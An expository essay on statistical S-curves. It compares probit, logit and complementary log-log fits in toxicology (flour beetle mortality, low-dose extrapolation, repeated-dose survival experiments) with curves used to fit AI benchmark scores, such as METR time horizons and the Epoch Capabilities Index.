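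In *Binomial Link Functions*, Murray and Munz simulated 1,000 responses from a normal curve, fitted probit, logit and complementary log-log curves to them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The probit, which was the correct model, fitted better than the logit in 69.5% of the runs, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. It fitted better than the complementary log-log, which is asymmetric, in 90.6% of the runs. But in the last run, whose results they print, the complementary log-log fitted best of the three.

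Given these figures, Berkson's seven comparisons are weak evidence about the shape of the tolerance distribution. The logistic did somewhat better, and fairly consistently, but most toxicity trials of the time used no more than a few hundred animals. The comparisons provide no evidence about whether a tolerance distribution exists.

### The beetles again

The choice of curve makes a visible difference in Strand's trials on flour beetles. In the two series that Bliss printed, 291 of 481 beetles died across eight concentrations of carbon disulphide. Statisticians have been refitting these counts ever since. *Beetles*, a worked example for the statistics program MultiBUGS, takes its comparison of three curves from a 1983 textbook by Dobson, and Murray and Munz fit the same three.

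Murray and Munz's third curve, the complementary log-log, is

P(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(α + βx)).

The complementary log-log curve leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly, so it is not symmetrical about its midpoint. As a tolerance distribution, it implies a long tail of unusually weak insects and few unusually tough ones. Fisher used this form in 1922 to estimate the number of microbes in a soil sample from the share of culture plates that became infected at each dilution.

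The table gives the number of beetles that died at each concentration and the number that each fitted curve predicts.

| Concentration (mg per litre) | Beetles | Died | Logit | Probit | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.1 | 59 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 53.0 | 60 | 13 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 56.9 | 62 | 18 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 21.0 |
| 60.8 | 56 | 28 | 33.9 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| 64.8 | 63 | 52 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 47.8 |
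| 68.7 | 59 | 53 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| 72.6 | 62 | 61 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| 76.5 | 60 | 60 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

The logit and the probit predict almost the same number of deaths at every concentration. Both predict too few deaths at the two weakest concentrations and too many at the next two. The complementary log-log is closer to the observed number at six of the eight concentrations.

The deviance measures total misfit and behaves much like chi-square. Here it should be around 6 if the curve is right, and only a value above 12.6 would be suspicious. It is 11.2 for the logit, 10.1 for the probit and 3.4 for the complementary log-log. The observed counts are therefore about 1.7 times as probable under the fitted probit as under the fitted logit, which is a small difference, but about 28 times as probable under the fitted complementary log-log as under the probit.

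The probit and logit curves both pass the standard test, so an analyst who fitted only the logit could reasonably have stopped there. But *Beetle Mortality*, an entry in the online data library OzDASL, reports that the logit line passes a nominal goodness-of-fit test and yet has a significant quadratic component, meaning that the points curve away from the line. The general test looks for every kind of departure at once, so it is less sensitive to a bend than a test designed to find one. The more specific test is easy to add for a benchmark curve because it requires only one more term in the fit.

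Even here, the better fit does not show what caused the bend. Bliss had discussed several possible causes of such bends. The uptake of poison might not follow log dose at low concentrations, and he straightened the lines of several fumigation trials by converting concentration to a hypothetical uptake. The poison might also act differently when weak, as when a low concentration of hydrocyanic acid stupefies insects and so protects them. A skewed tolerance distribution could also produce the bend, and the 481 deaths and survivals are consistent with any of these causes. The beetle data have become a stock example, probably because the three curves differ more clearly on them than on most data.

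### Extrapolating to very low doses

Even with the beetles, the choice of curve barely changes the midpoint. The estimated LD50 is 59.1 milligrams per litre with the logit, 59.0 with the probit and 60.1 with the complementary log-log. But the estimated dose that would kill one beetle in 100,000 is 27 milligrams per litre with the logit, 36 with the probit and 19 with the complementary log-log. At 27 milligrams per litre, where the logit predicts one death in 100,000, the probit predicts about two in 100 billion.

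Safety regulators have to care about such small risks, because a chemical that causes cancer in one person in 100,000 may reach millions of people. No laboratory can measure a risk that small, so in the 1960s and 1970s toxicologists extrapolated from the high doses they could test. The Food Standards Agency's *Evaluation of empirical form of dose response* describes one proposal, a "virtually safe dose" at which a probit line predicts an arbitrary tiny risk such as one in 100 million. *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* sets out a later version with that risk level and a slope of one probit per tenfold increase in dose. A shallow slope was meant to be cautious, because a shallow line falls to a tiny risk only at a very low dose.

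That slope is the same as the invented benchmark's, so the comparison of tails applies directly. The dose with a risk of one in 100 million is about 410,000 times smaller than the midpoint dose on the normal curve, and about 110 billion times smaller on the matched logistic. These "safe" doses differ by a factor of roughly 270,000, although the two curves are within about a percentage point of each other at every dose. How cautious the "safe" dose was therefore depended largely on which curve the toxicologist picked.

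Curves that fit the same data well can give very different risks at low doses. IARC's *Model Fitting*, a chapter on the statistics of animal cancer studies, reports a lifetime feeding experiment in mice with the insecticide dieldrin. Liver tumours appeared in 17 of 156 mice on no dieldrin, 11 of 60 at 1.25 parts per million, 25 of 58 at 2.5 and 44 of 60 at 5. A complementary log-log curve and a probit curve both fit these counts well when each includes an allowance for tumours that occur anyway. At about 0.14 parts per million, the probit gives an added risk of one in 100,000, while the complementary log-log gives about 3 in 1,000, some 300 times higher.

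The argument returned in 2009, after a committee of the US National Research Council recommended estimating some low-dose risks from a log-normal distribution of human sensitivity. In *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009) replaced the log-normal in the committee's worked example with a gamma distribution that agreed closely with it over most of the observable range. At the dose where the log-normal gave a risk of one in 100,000, the gamma gave one in 100. They then fitted three distributions to 198 sets of data on how people differ in handling chemicals. The log-normal fitted best in 38, the gamma in 77 and a shifted log-gamma in 83, mostly by very small margins.

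Their paper also weakens the main theoretical reason for expecting a normal curve. If a person's sensitivity is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is a sum of many terms, and the central limit theorem implies that such sums are close to normally distributed. Bliss relied on the same tendency when he treated an animal as an average over its cells. But the approximation is worst in the tails. In one of their calculations, sensitivity was the product of ten independent factors, and the log-normal was accurate for risks between 10% and 90% but predicted a risk of one in 100 million where the true risk was one in 100,000. They also pointed out that a distribution could match the log-normal exactly at every risk above 1% and then fall to zero at half the dose that gives a 1% risk. Data from doses with risks above 1% could never rule out such a distribution.

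Crump (1984) had earlier proposed a way around the problem. His "benchmark dose", which is unrelated to AI benchmarks, is a lower confidence limit on the dose that raises the response by a set amount, such as 1% or 10%. It normally depends little on the choice of curve because it doesn't extrapolate far below the experimental range. A regulator can then apply an explicit safety margin instead of relying on the tail of a fitted curve.

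### Which curve for a benchmark

Most fits to benchmark scores assume a logistic curve, often for the convenience that Berkson recommended. Computers have removed the labour of fitting a probit, but the logistic is built into the standard software and connects naturally to item response theory. Choosing it does no harm when estimating the compute at which models reach 50% on a benchmark. When scores scatter as widely as Zhang and colleagues found, a logistic and a normal curve would give nearly the same midpoint and, after conversion, nearly the same spread.

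Forecasts of when models will saturate a benchmark are much less reliable. On the invented benchmark, a 99% score takes 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the normal curve and 1.8 × 10²⁷ on the logistic. The error calculated from either fit leaves out this difference, because it assumes that the chosen curve is right. The same problem occurs at the lower end, where it resembles the regulator's. The estimated compute at which models first solve one in 1,000 tasks of a dangerous kind is 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP on the normal curve and 2.3 × 10²⁰ on the logistic. Estimates of this kind should be reported from at least two curves.

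When researchers combine benchmarks into one scale of capability, as Ho and colleagues did and as Epoch AI does for its index, they allow the curves different slopes but give them all the same basic shape. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should share one. If a benchmark's true curve is normal, a model that scores 99% on it is 2.33 spreads above the midpoint, but a logistic curve would place it 2.75 above. The logistic would therefore overstate that model's lead over the others, and the error would grow as its score approached 100%.

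Errors of this sort could make steady improvement look like acceleration, or the reverse, if newer and harder benchmarks have systematically different shapes from older ones. Changing the curve would probably have little effect on the ranking of models or on the conclusion that they are improving. A conclusion about acceleration is more sensitive to the curve, so it makes sense to refit the scale with other curves. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it, but its survival would be weaker evidence in its favor, since each refit might still impose a single shape on every benchmark.

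### What a good fit says about mechanism

The logistic curve can be derived from models of population growth, self-accelerating reactions and adsorption. In 1973 the economist McFadden also linked it to a theory of how people choose between alternatives. Because the curve has so many possible origins, a good logistic fit can't show which process produced the data. A good probit fit can't show that individuals have fixed thresholds either, because the normal curve could describe something other than thresholds.

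The fitted constants can be more informative than the shape, because data can hardly rule out a mechanism that predicts only an S-shape but can rule out one that predicts a constant in advance. In the adsorption equation, n depends on the molecular state of the drug before and after adsorption, and according to Bliss it is usually 1 or 2. Fitting a logit to the beetle data implies an n of about 15. The curve fits passably, but adsorption with so large an n looks very unlikely. Fisher's argument from diluted microbes fails in the same way. It requires e^(α + βx) to be proportional to the dose, but the beetle fit makes it proportional to the dose raised to a power of about 9.6.

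Toxicologists had to infer the tolerance distribution from totals, but benchmark researchers can estimate how hard each item is and look at the distribution directly, as Sun and colleagues did. If the difficulties have wide gaps, a smooth logistic curve might still summarize the scores well, especially with only a few models, but it would misdescribe the items.

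## From insects to test items: three different S-curves

By the early 1940s, psychologists were estimating the difficulty of individual test items with nearly the same calculation that toxicologists used on insects. That work produced three S-curves that look alike, but only one of them corresponds to the curve for a batch of beetles.

### From lifted weights to examination questions

In the weight judgements Fechner studied, a person is right about half the time when the weights are nearly equal, and more often as the difference grows. Fechner converted each share of right answers into a distance along the normal curve, which he expected to be proportional to the difference in weight.

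Later psychologists improved the fit, as Finney recounts. In 1879 Müller realised that the conversion makes some points more reliable than others, so he weighted each point by z², where z is the height of the normal curve. Around 1910 Urban had people lift a 100-gram standard before each of seven weights between 84 and 108 grams. He pointed out that Müller had ignored the chance variation in the proportions, and divided by pq to allow for it. The result, z²/(pq), is the weight of one insect in probit analysis. Thomson then corrected Urban's standard errors and his test of fit. By 1919 the psychologists mainly lacked two refinements that Bliss and Fisher published in 1935: taking the weights from the fitted line, and a way to use results of 0% and 100%.

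The biologists did not start from this work. Gaddum's 1933 method was much like Urban's and Thomson's, with simpler standard errors, and Bliss had already defined a probit when he came across Gaddum's memorandum. The psychologists seem not to have noticed that toxicologists had taken up their method and improved it. Ferguson used the old version, under its old name, the constant process, to select items for mental tests in 1942. Lawley (1943), in *On Problems connected with Item Selection and Test Construction*, worked out the mathematics of Ferguson's approach and came close to deriving the maximum likelihood fit independently. Finney joined the two traditions in 1944 by running a probit analysis on Ferguson's data.

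Lawley sorted the people who attempt an item into groups of nearly equal ability. Each group stands in for a batch of insects, ability for the dose, and a right answer for a death. He assumed that a person of ability x answers correctly with probability

P(x) = F((x − a)/s),

where F is again the cumulative normal curve. The constant a is the ability at which half the people pass the item. Lawley called it the limen, the psychophysicists' word for a threshold. The constant s measures how gradually the chance of passing rises with ability.

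Lawley's formula is Bliss's with different letters, but Lawley's s is a property of a single test item, while Bliss's σ is the spread of tolerances among many insects. The item would have the same curve even if it were the only one on the test.

Ability also differs from dose in that it cannot be measured directly. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, described a way round this, which he credited to Tucker. The analyst gives a very long test to a very large group and uses the total score as a stand-in for ability. The analyst then stretches or compresses the score scale until every item's curve is normal, and finds each item's constants by probit analysis. If no single rescaling works for all the items, the theory does not apply. Because the scale can always be adjusted to fit any one item, the theory is supported only when one scale fits many items at once. Item response theory grew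 out of this approach, and most current versions replace the normal curve with the logistic.

### One grid of results, three curves

Testing several models on a benchmark produces a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each item.

A single column, with the models in order of ability, gives the item response curve. For people, these curves can be very gradual. On one item in Lord's data, his formula gives someone two standard deviations below average ability a 28% chance of a right answer, an average person a 75% chance, and someone two standard deviations above average a 97% chance.

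A single row, with the items ordered from easiest to hardest, gives one model's success curve, which falls as the items get harder. The average of each row is that model's score, and the scores of all the models together form the benchmark curve.

| Curve | Stays fixed | Varies | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Meaning of a steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item response curve | One item | Models | Ability of the model | Chance of solving the item | The item separates weaker from stronger models sharply |
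| Success curve | One model | Items | Difficulty of the item | Chance of solving it | The model goes from reliable to hopeless over a small range of difficulty |
| Benchmark curve | The whole set of items | Models | Compute or ability | Share of items solved | The items are about equally hard, and each separates models sharply |

Of the three curves, only the benchmark curve matches the toxicologist's population curve, because each point shows how many members of a whole population respond to one dose. An ordinary insect trial can't produce the other two, because a beetle that dies once doesn't provide enough data for its own response curve, and researchers can't rank beetles by tolerance before poisoning them.

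METR's time horizons come from success curves. The difficulty of a task is the time t that a skilled person needs for it, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance that a model solves it as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The chance is 50% at t = h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The steepness of the curve is β. The 80% horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. METR fits one such curve to each model, using about 230 tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

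The horizon h is the midpoint of a curve, like an ED50, but it is a difficulty that describes one model rather than a dose that describes a population of organisms. METR's well-known chart plots these midpoints against release dates, so it shows how the success curve moves from model to model. There is no reason to expect this chart to flatten at the top, as a benchmark curve must.

Success curves are sensitive to results on tasks far from the midpoint. When METR altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's real failures on easy tasks had flattened the logistic curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. METR also found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a separate slope for each, apparently because the separate slopes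 added more noise than information.

A model can succeed on 50% of tasks of a given length without having an even chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Much of the gradual fall in a success curve therefore comes from differences in how hard tasks of the same length are for the model.

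### The benchmark curve is an average of item curves

A benchmark score is an average over items, as in Sun and colleagues' formula, so the benchmark curve is the average of the item response curves. Lord showed the same for mental tests, and he used hypothetical tests of 100 items to illustrate how the curve depends on the items' difficulties. In three of them the items all separate people equally well, and only the difficulties differ. With ability scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, his formulas give these expected scores:

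| Items in the test | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of middling difficulty (half the group passes each) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| All hard (14% of the group passes each) | 1% | 12% | 42% |
| Mixed, from very easy to very hard | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Every item in these tests has a response curve with a spread of 2 standard deviations of ability. In the first test all the curves coincide, so the whole test's curve also has a spread of 2. In the mixed test, the items' midpoints have a standard deviation of 2.24, and the whole test's curve has a spread of 3 because the variances add: 2² + 2.24² ≈ 3².

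Lawley had derived this rule nine years earlier for items with normally distributed difficulties and equal values of s. He then estimated the two variances for an intelligence test of 100 items taken by 249 children of about eleven. The variance within items was 1.26 and the variance of the difficulties was 0.44, so the variance of the whole curve was 1.70. Reading the slope of that curve as the spread of difficulty would have given a standard deviation of 1.30 instead of 0.66.

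The tolerance model is the special case in which s is zero, and an observed slope can't show whether that case holds. The invented benchmark of 400 items had a curve with a spread of one factor of ten in compute. Items with sharp thresholds would produce that curve if their difficulties had a standard deviation of one factor of ten. So would items whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.8 factors of ten and whose own curves have a spread of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Expected scores would be identical at every level of compute, so distinguishing the two cases would require results for individual items.

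The sharpness of the items also affects how much their difficulty should vary. With the items available, Lawley recommended a fairly narrow range of difficulty. He agreed that sharper items would call for the wide range that test builders had often assumed was needed to separate people at every level. Lord compared five hypothetical tests and found that the one with equally difficult items separated people best everywhere within 2.5 standard deviations of the average, a range that includes about 99% of the group. A benchmark of equally hard items is therefore limited to a narrow range of models only if its items are sharp.

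### The slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who read a benchmark's slope as the spread of its tasks' difficulty, model the score of a model on a benchmark as

score = logistic(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. In bioassay terms, C is the dose, D is the ED50, and the spread of tolerances is proportional to 1/α.

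Their reason for choosing the logistic also fits the threshold picture. They suppose that a score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and they use the logistic to smooth the corners. Evenly spread tolerances would produce that straight line.

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a model needs about 35 more points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI. The standard deviation of a logistic distribution is 1.81 divided by its slope. If we read the curves as tolerance distributions, the difficulties have a standard deviation of about 9 points on ARC-AGI and about 23 on WeirdML, which is more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet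 and GPT-5.

These figures are better treated as upper limits. The index uses only benchmark totals, as did Ho and colleagues, whose 1,324 scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. A benchmark's curve would be flatter if success on each item rose gradually with ability, just as it is when items vary in difficulty, and the totals can't separate the two effects.

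A benchmark can also look flat because it depends on a skill that the common scale measures badly. Item response theory in Lawley's and Lord's form assumes that all the items measure one ability. Ho and colleagues assume the same for whole benchmarks, though they acknowledge that it isn't strictly true. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Deviations like these act as noise in each model's horizontal position, which generally makes a fitted curve shallower.

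### Measuring difficulty without a model

Benchmark researchers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can measure how hard an item is before any model attempts it, most obviously by timing how long people take to solve it. These times can help explain benchmark curves only if the items that take people longer are also harder for models.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BRIDGE*. They collected pass or fail results for many models on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, covering about half of the possible pairs of model and task. Where METR had run a model several times on a task, Liu and colleagues counted the task as solved if at least half the runs succeeded. They then fitted an item response model that gave each task its own difficulty and sharpness, without using any human completion times.

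On METR's 170 tasks, the estimated difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues used this line to predict human times for tasks on the other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with recorded human solving times, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time. However, the R² was only 0.45, and the comparison left out every task that no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks have only rough time bands, the typical prediction rose from each band to the next. Liu and colleagues also estimated, from the models' results alone, that the length of task the best models can solve doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

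An analyst could convert the time humans take on each benchmark item into a difficulty, then predict how steep the benchmark curve should be. The equivalent for insects would be a body measurement, such as weight, that predicted each beetle's tolerance well enough to reconstruct the mortality curve without a poison trial. If the real benchmark curve were much shallower than predicted, the gap would indicate how much of its width comes from items on which success rises gradually or from a poor ability scale. Judging by published work, nobody has yet run this test against training compute.

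In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty does not rise in a straight line with human time. They let the relation take any shape in which longer tasks are never easier on average. The resulting curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and it predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. On Liu and colleagues' line, difficulty rises by about 2.8 units from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, and by the same amount from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian find the first step much smaller. A benchmark made only of 2- to 30-minute tasks could therefore have a steep curve, as if its items were nearly equal in difficulty, even though some take people fifteen times as long as others.

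The two findings are compatible. METR's tasks range from single computer operations to AI research problems, so a straight line can account for most of the variance overall and still be wrong in the middle. The straight line is probably good enough for setting a rough scale of difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian's version is safer for predicting the curve of one benchmark with a narrow range of task lengths.

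Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks rely on such guesses, because too few people had completed them or the timings were unusable. According to METR's analysis, this noise would generally make 80% horizons too low and the 50% horizons of the strongest models too high.

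Noise in the human times affects the trend less than it affects the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

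Timing people becomes harder as models improve. METR warns on its page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. Its latest update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Few people can attempt a task that takes weeks, so the difficulty of the longest items will depend more on experts' guesses than on measured times.

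## Fixed thresholds or chance outcomes

The slope of a benchmark curve can't show whether its items differ widely in difficulty or whether the chance of success on each one rises gradually. Toxicologists have debated the same ambiguity for roughly a century, asking why some animals survive a dose that kills others. They found an experiment that can help settle the question, and it is much easier to run on a benchmark than on animals.

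### Two explanations of one curve

Toxicologists now use the term individual tolerance for Bliss's explanation, that animals differ in their thresholds. Under the rival explanation, stochastic death, all the animals are equally susceptible, and any dose above a common threshold gives each a chance of dying that rises with the dose. Chance explanations are older than Bliss's work. According to *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*, most biologists rejected an early "unimolecular" theory of this kind in favor of variation between individuals, the idea that Trevan built on. Radiation biologists were the main exception.

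Suppose a dose kills half of a large population. Half the animals may have thresholds below that dose, or every animal may have a 50% chance of dying. An experimenter who treats 30 animals chosen at random should expect 15 deaths in both cases, with the same scatter around 15, because a randomly chosen animal has a 50% chance of dying either way. Testing new batches at other doses gives the same S-shaped curve under both explanations, so an ordinary dose-response trial can't separate them, however large it is.

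### Giving the survivors a second dose

*A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival under Dynamic Chemical Stress* (Ashauer, Thorbek and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical experiment that could distinguish fixed thresholds from chance. A short pulse of a chemical kills 50 of 100 fish. The survivors have enough time to clear the chemical and recover, then receive the same pulse again. If the fish have fixed thresholds, none of the survivors die, because the first pulse killed every fish whose threshold it exceeded. If death is a matter of chance, 25 of the remaining 50 die, and a third pulse would kill another 12 or 13.

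The prediction depends on the survivors recovering fully between pulses. Fish that still carry damage from the first pulse may die in the second even if their thresholds are fixed. The first pulse can also make survivors hardier, for example by switching on enzymes that break the chemical down, which would reduce later deaths even without selection of tougher fish.

Whether deaths are explained by individual tolerance or by chance matters to regulators because farmers often spray a crop several times. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on pesticide risks, used stochastic death to simulate newts in its *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment* for amphibians and reptiles. If a concentration kills 80% of animals over seven days, the daily chance of dying, p, satisfies 0.2 = (1 − p)⁷, so p is about 20%. A newt repeatedly exposed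 to this concentration will almost certainly die in the simulation. Under individual tolerance, the most tolerant newts would survive any number of such exposures.

### What repeated doses have shown

Newman and McCloskey challenged the standard view in their 2000 paper *The individual tolerance concept is not the sole explanation for the probit dose-effect model*. They exposed mosquitofish to pulses of sodium chloride or pentachlorophenol. Nyman, Schirmer and Ashauer (2012), in *Toxicokinetic-toxicodynamic modelling of survival of Gammarus pulex in multiple pulse exposures*, report that the results suggested that chance determined which fish survived. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the insecticide diazinon killed the freshwater shrimp *Gammarus pulex* in a clearly stochastic pattern.

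Their own experiment on the same shrimp gave a result between the two predictions. They used propiconazole, a fungicide, at a concentration meant to kill about 30% in a day. One group of 70 had two days between pulses and another had six. The first pulse killed about 30% of one group and 20% of the other, and the second killed 8% and 9%. The second pulse should have killed about the same proportion as the first if deaths were due to chance alone, and none if the shrimp had fixed thresholds and recovered fully between pulses. Some of the later deaths were probably not caused by the fungicide, since 10% of the untreated shrimp died over the ten days.

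Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, ran a longer experiment on ground beetles caught either in unsprayed meadows or in fields of oilseed rape, which farmers spray regularly. Each beetle received a drop containing the same amount of insecticide. About four weeks later, half of the survivors received the same dose again and half received only the solvent. The team repeated this once more after the second dose.

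| | Meadow: insecticide | Meadow: solvent only | Oilseed rape: insecticide | Oilseed rape: solvent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 53.8% of 160 died | 17.5% of 40 | 28.1% of 160 | 12.5% of 40 |
| Second dose | 18.9% of 37 | 13.5% of 37 | 32.8% of 58 | 15.8% of 57 |
| Third dose | 6.7% of 15 | 26.7% of 15 | 11.8% of 17 | 9.1% of 22 |

The results for the meadow beetles fit individual tolerance well. If each beetle had faced a 53.8% risk of death at every dose, about 20 of the 37 would have died after the second. Only 7 did, compared with 5 in the solvent group of the same size. In the beetles from oilseed rape, the second dose killed at least as large a share as the first and about twice as many as the solvent alone, which looks like chance. The third dose killed 2 of 17 beetles, a sample too small to settle anything.

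Sowa and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier spraying by farmers. In their account, it had already killed the weakest beetles in the oilseed rape, so the remaining ones had similar tolerances and died at a nearly constant rate. But fixed tolerances, however similar, would not produce a constant death rate. The first laboratory dose would have killed every beetle whose tolerance it exceeded, and the same dose given again would have killed none. For a third of the survivors to die from the second dose, something about them must change between doses, through lasting damage or chance. Their explanation could still be right if spraying reduced the differences between beetles but left the chance element unchanged.

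They also argue that stochastic death contradicts natural selection, because insects evolve resistance. That is a good argument against the claim that all animals are equally susceptible. But resistance can evolve whenever some animals have better odds of survival than others and their offspring inherit those odds, even if chance plays a part in each death.

In a follow-up, Sowa, Ziółkowska and Filipiak (2026), in *Landscape complexity and agricultural pressure at the habitat-level scale*, gave laboratory-bred beetles of the same species two doses ten days apart, each estimated to kill half. Of 103 beetles dosed with cypermethrin, at least 57 survived both doses, since the team measured an enzyme in that many survivors. About 26 would be expected to survive if deaths were due to chance, and about 52 if each beetle had a fixed threshold. The result favors fixed thresholds, but chance would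 also leave 57 alive if the doses were weaker than estimated and each killed only about a quarter.

### One model for both explanations

Ecotoxicologists usually analyse such experiments with the general unified threshold model of survival, or GUTS. Instead of the dose itself, it tracks the damage D inside the animal. In its simpler form,

dD/dt = k(C − D),

where C is the concentration outside the animal and k sets how quickly damage builds up and fades. The stochastic-death version gives every animal the same threshold z. While D is above z, the risk of dying per day is b(D − z), where b is a constant, and the chance of surviving is e raised to minus the total risk accumulated so far. In the individual-tolerance version, thresholds vary and the share killed is

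1/(1 + (M/m)^−β),

where M is the highest damage reached so far, m is the median threshold and β sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of damage. Both versions also allow for background deaths.

The individual-tolerance version uses the highest damage so far, so a second identical pulse kills animals only if damage left over from the first pushes the peak higher. If many animals do die the second time, the model fits only if recovery is slow. Nyman and colleagues found this in their shrimp, with recovery times of 4.2 to 8.5 days in the individual-tolerance fits and less than three days in the stochastic-death fits. An independent measurement of recovery could help to decide between the two versions.

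Sowa and colleagues found that neither version was clearly better for the meadow beetles and that stochastic death was slightly better for the others. Ashauer (2024), who works for the pesticide maker Syngenta and helped to develop GUTS, objected to how they had entered the doses in *Correspondence on “Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles”*. He pointed out that the software draws a straight line between successive entries, so it had started the second and third exposures a day early, which tripled them. His corrected fits favored stochastic death for both groups of beetles, but he did not think they favored it by enough to rule out individual tolerance.

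Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Rebuttal to Correspondence on "Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles"*, say the correction is closer to data manipulation and show that the software drew three peaks of the same height. Equal heights don't answer the objection, because a pulse that rises over a day and then falls over half a day has three times the area of one that only falls over half a day. They are more convincing when they call Ashauer's recovery times unrealistic, since the individual-tolerance fits gave 174 days for the meadow beetles and 638 for the others. But the stochastic-death fits gave only 2 and 8 days, so this objection counts against individual tolerance, the explanation Sowa and colleagues prefer.

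Across more than 100 data sets, according to Ashauer, neither the fixed-threshold version nor the chance version of GUTS consistently fits better. The full model includes both varying thresholds and chance, and researchers usually fit the two versions separately only because their data can't pin down all the parameters at once. In *Scientific Opinion on the state of the art* (Ockleford, Adriaanse and colleagues, 2018), EFSA considered GUTS ready for use in assessing pesticide risks to aquatic animals. Sowa and colleagues report that EFSA advises using both versions unless one clearly fails to describe the data. Laskowski co-wrote EFSA's opinion, but in a 2024 reply he, Sowa and Bednarska recommended removing stochastic death, the chance component, from GUTS.

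### How the two spreads combine

Benchmark items can also combine fixed differences with chance. Let aᵢ be the difficulty of item i on the scale of log compute, and suppose that difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. On each attempt, chance shifts the difficulty by an amount e, drawn afresh from a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation t. A model at log compute x solves the item if

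x ≥ aᵢ + e.

For a single item, aᵢ is fixed and only e varies, so the item response curve is F((x − aᵢ)/t). For a whole benchmark, both vary. The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The expected score is therefore

P(x) = F((x − μ)/√(s² + t²)).

This is why Lawley's variances add. Setting t to zero gives the individual tolerance model, and setting s to zero gives a model in which all items are equally hard and their outcomes differ only by chance.

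If the invented benchmark's spread of one factor of ten comes from an s of 0.8 and a t of 0.6, reading the slope as the spread of difficulty overstates that spread by 25%. A small t matters very little because s and t are squared before they are added. If t were 0.3, the same curve would need an s of 0.95, and the overstatement would be 5%.

### Running a model twice on every item

Suppose a model attempts every item twice and solves item i with probability pᵢ each time. Its expected score, m, is the average of the pᵢ. The share of items it gets right in both of two independent runs, q, is on average the mean of pᵢ², which equals m² plus the variance of the pᵢ. A single right-or-wrong result has a total variance of m(1 − m), so the share of the variance that lies between items is

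(q − m²)/(m(1 − m)).

If a model scores 50% on each of two runs and gets 45% of items right both times, the share is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.25, or 80%. The other 20% is chance within items. The table shows the results two runs would give for a model at the midpoint of four benchmarks, each with a combined spread of a factor of ten.

| Spread of difficulty (s) | Spread within items (t) | Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times | Variance between items |
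|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.98 | 0.22 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% | 28% | 36% | 44% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

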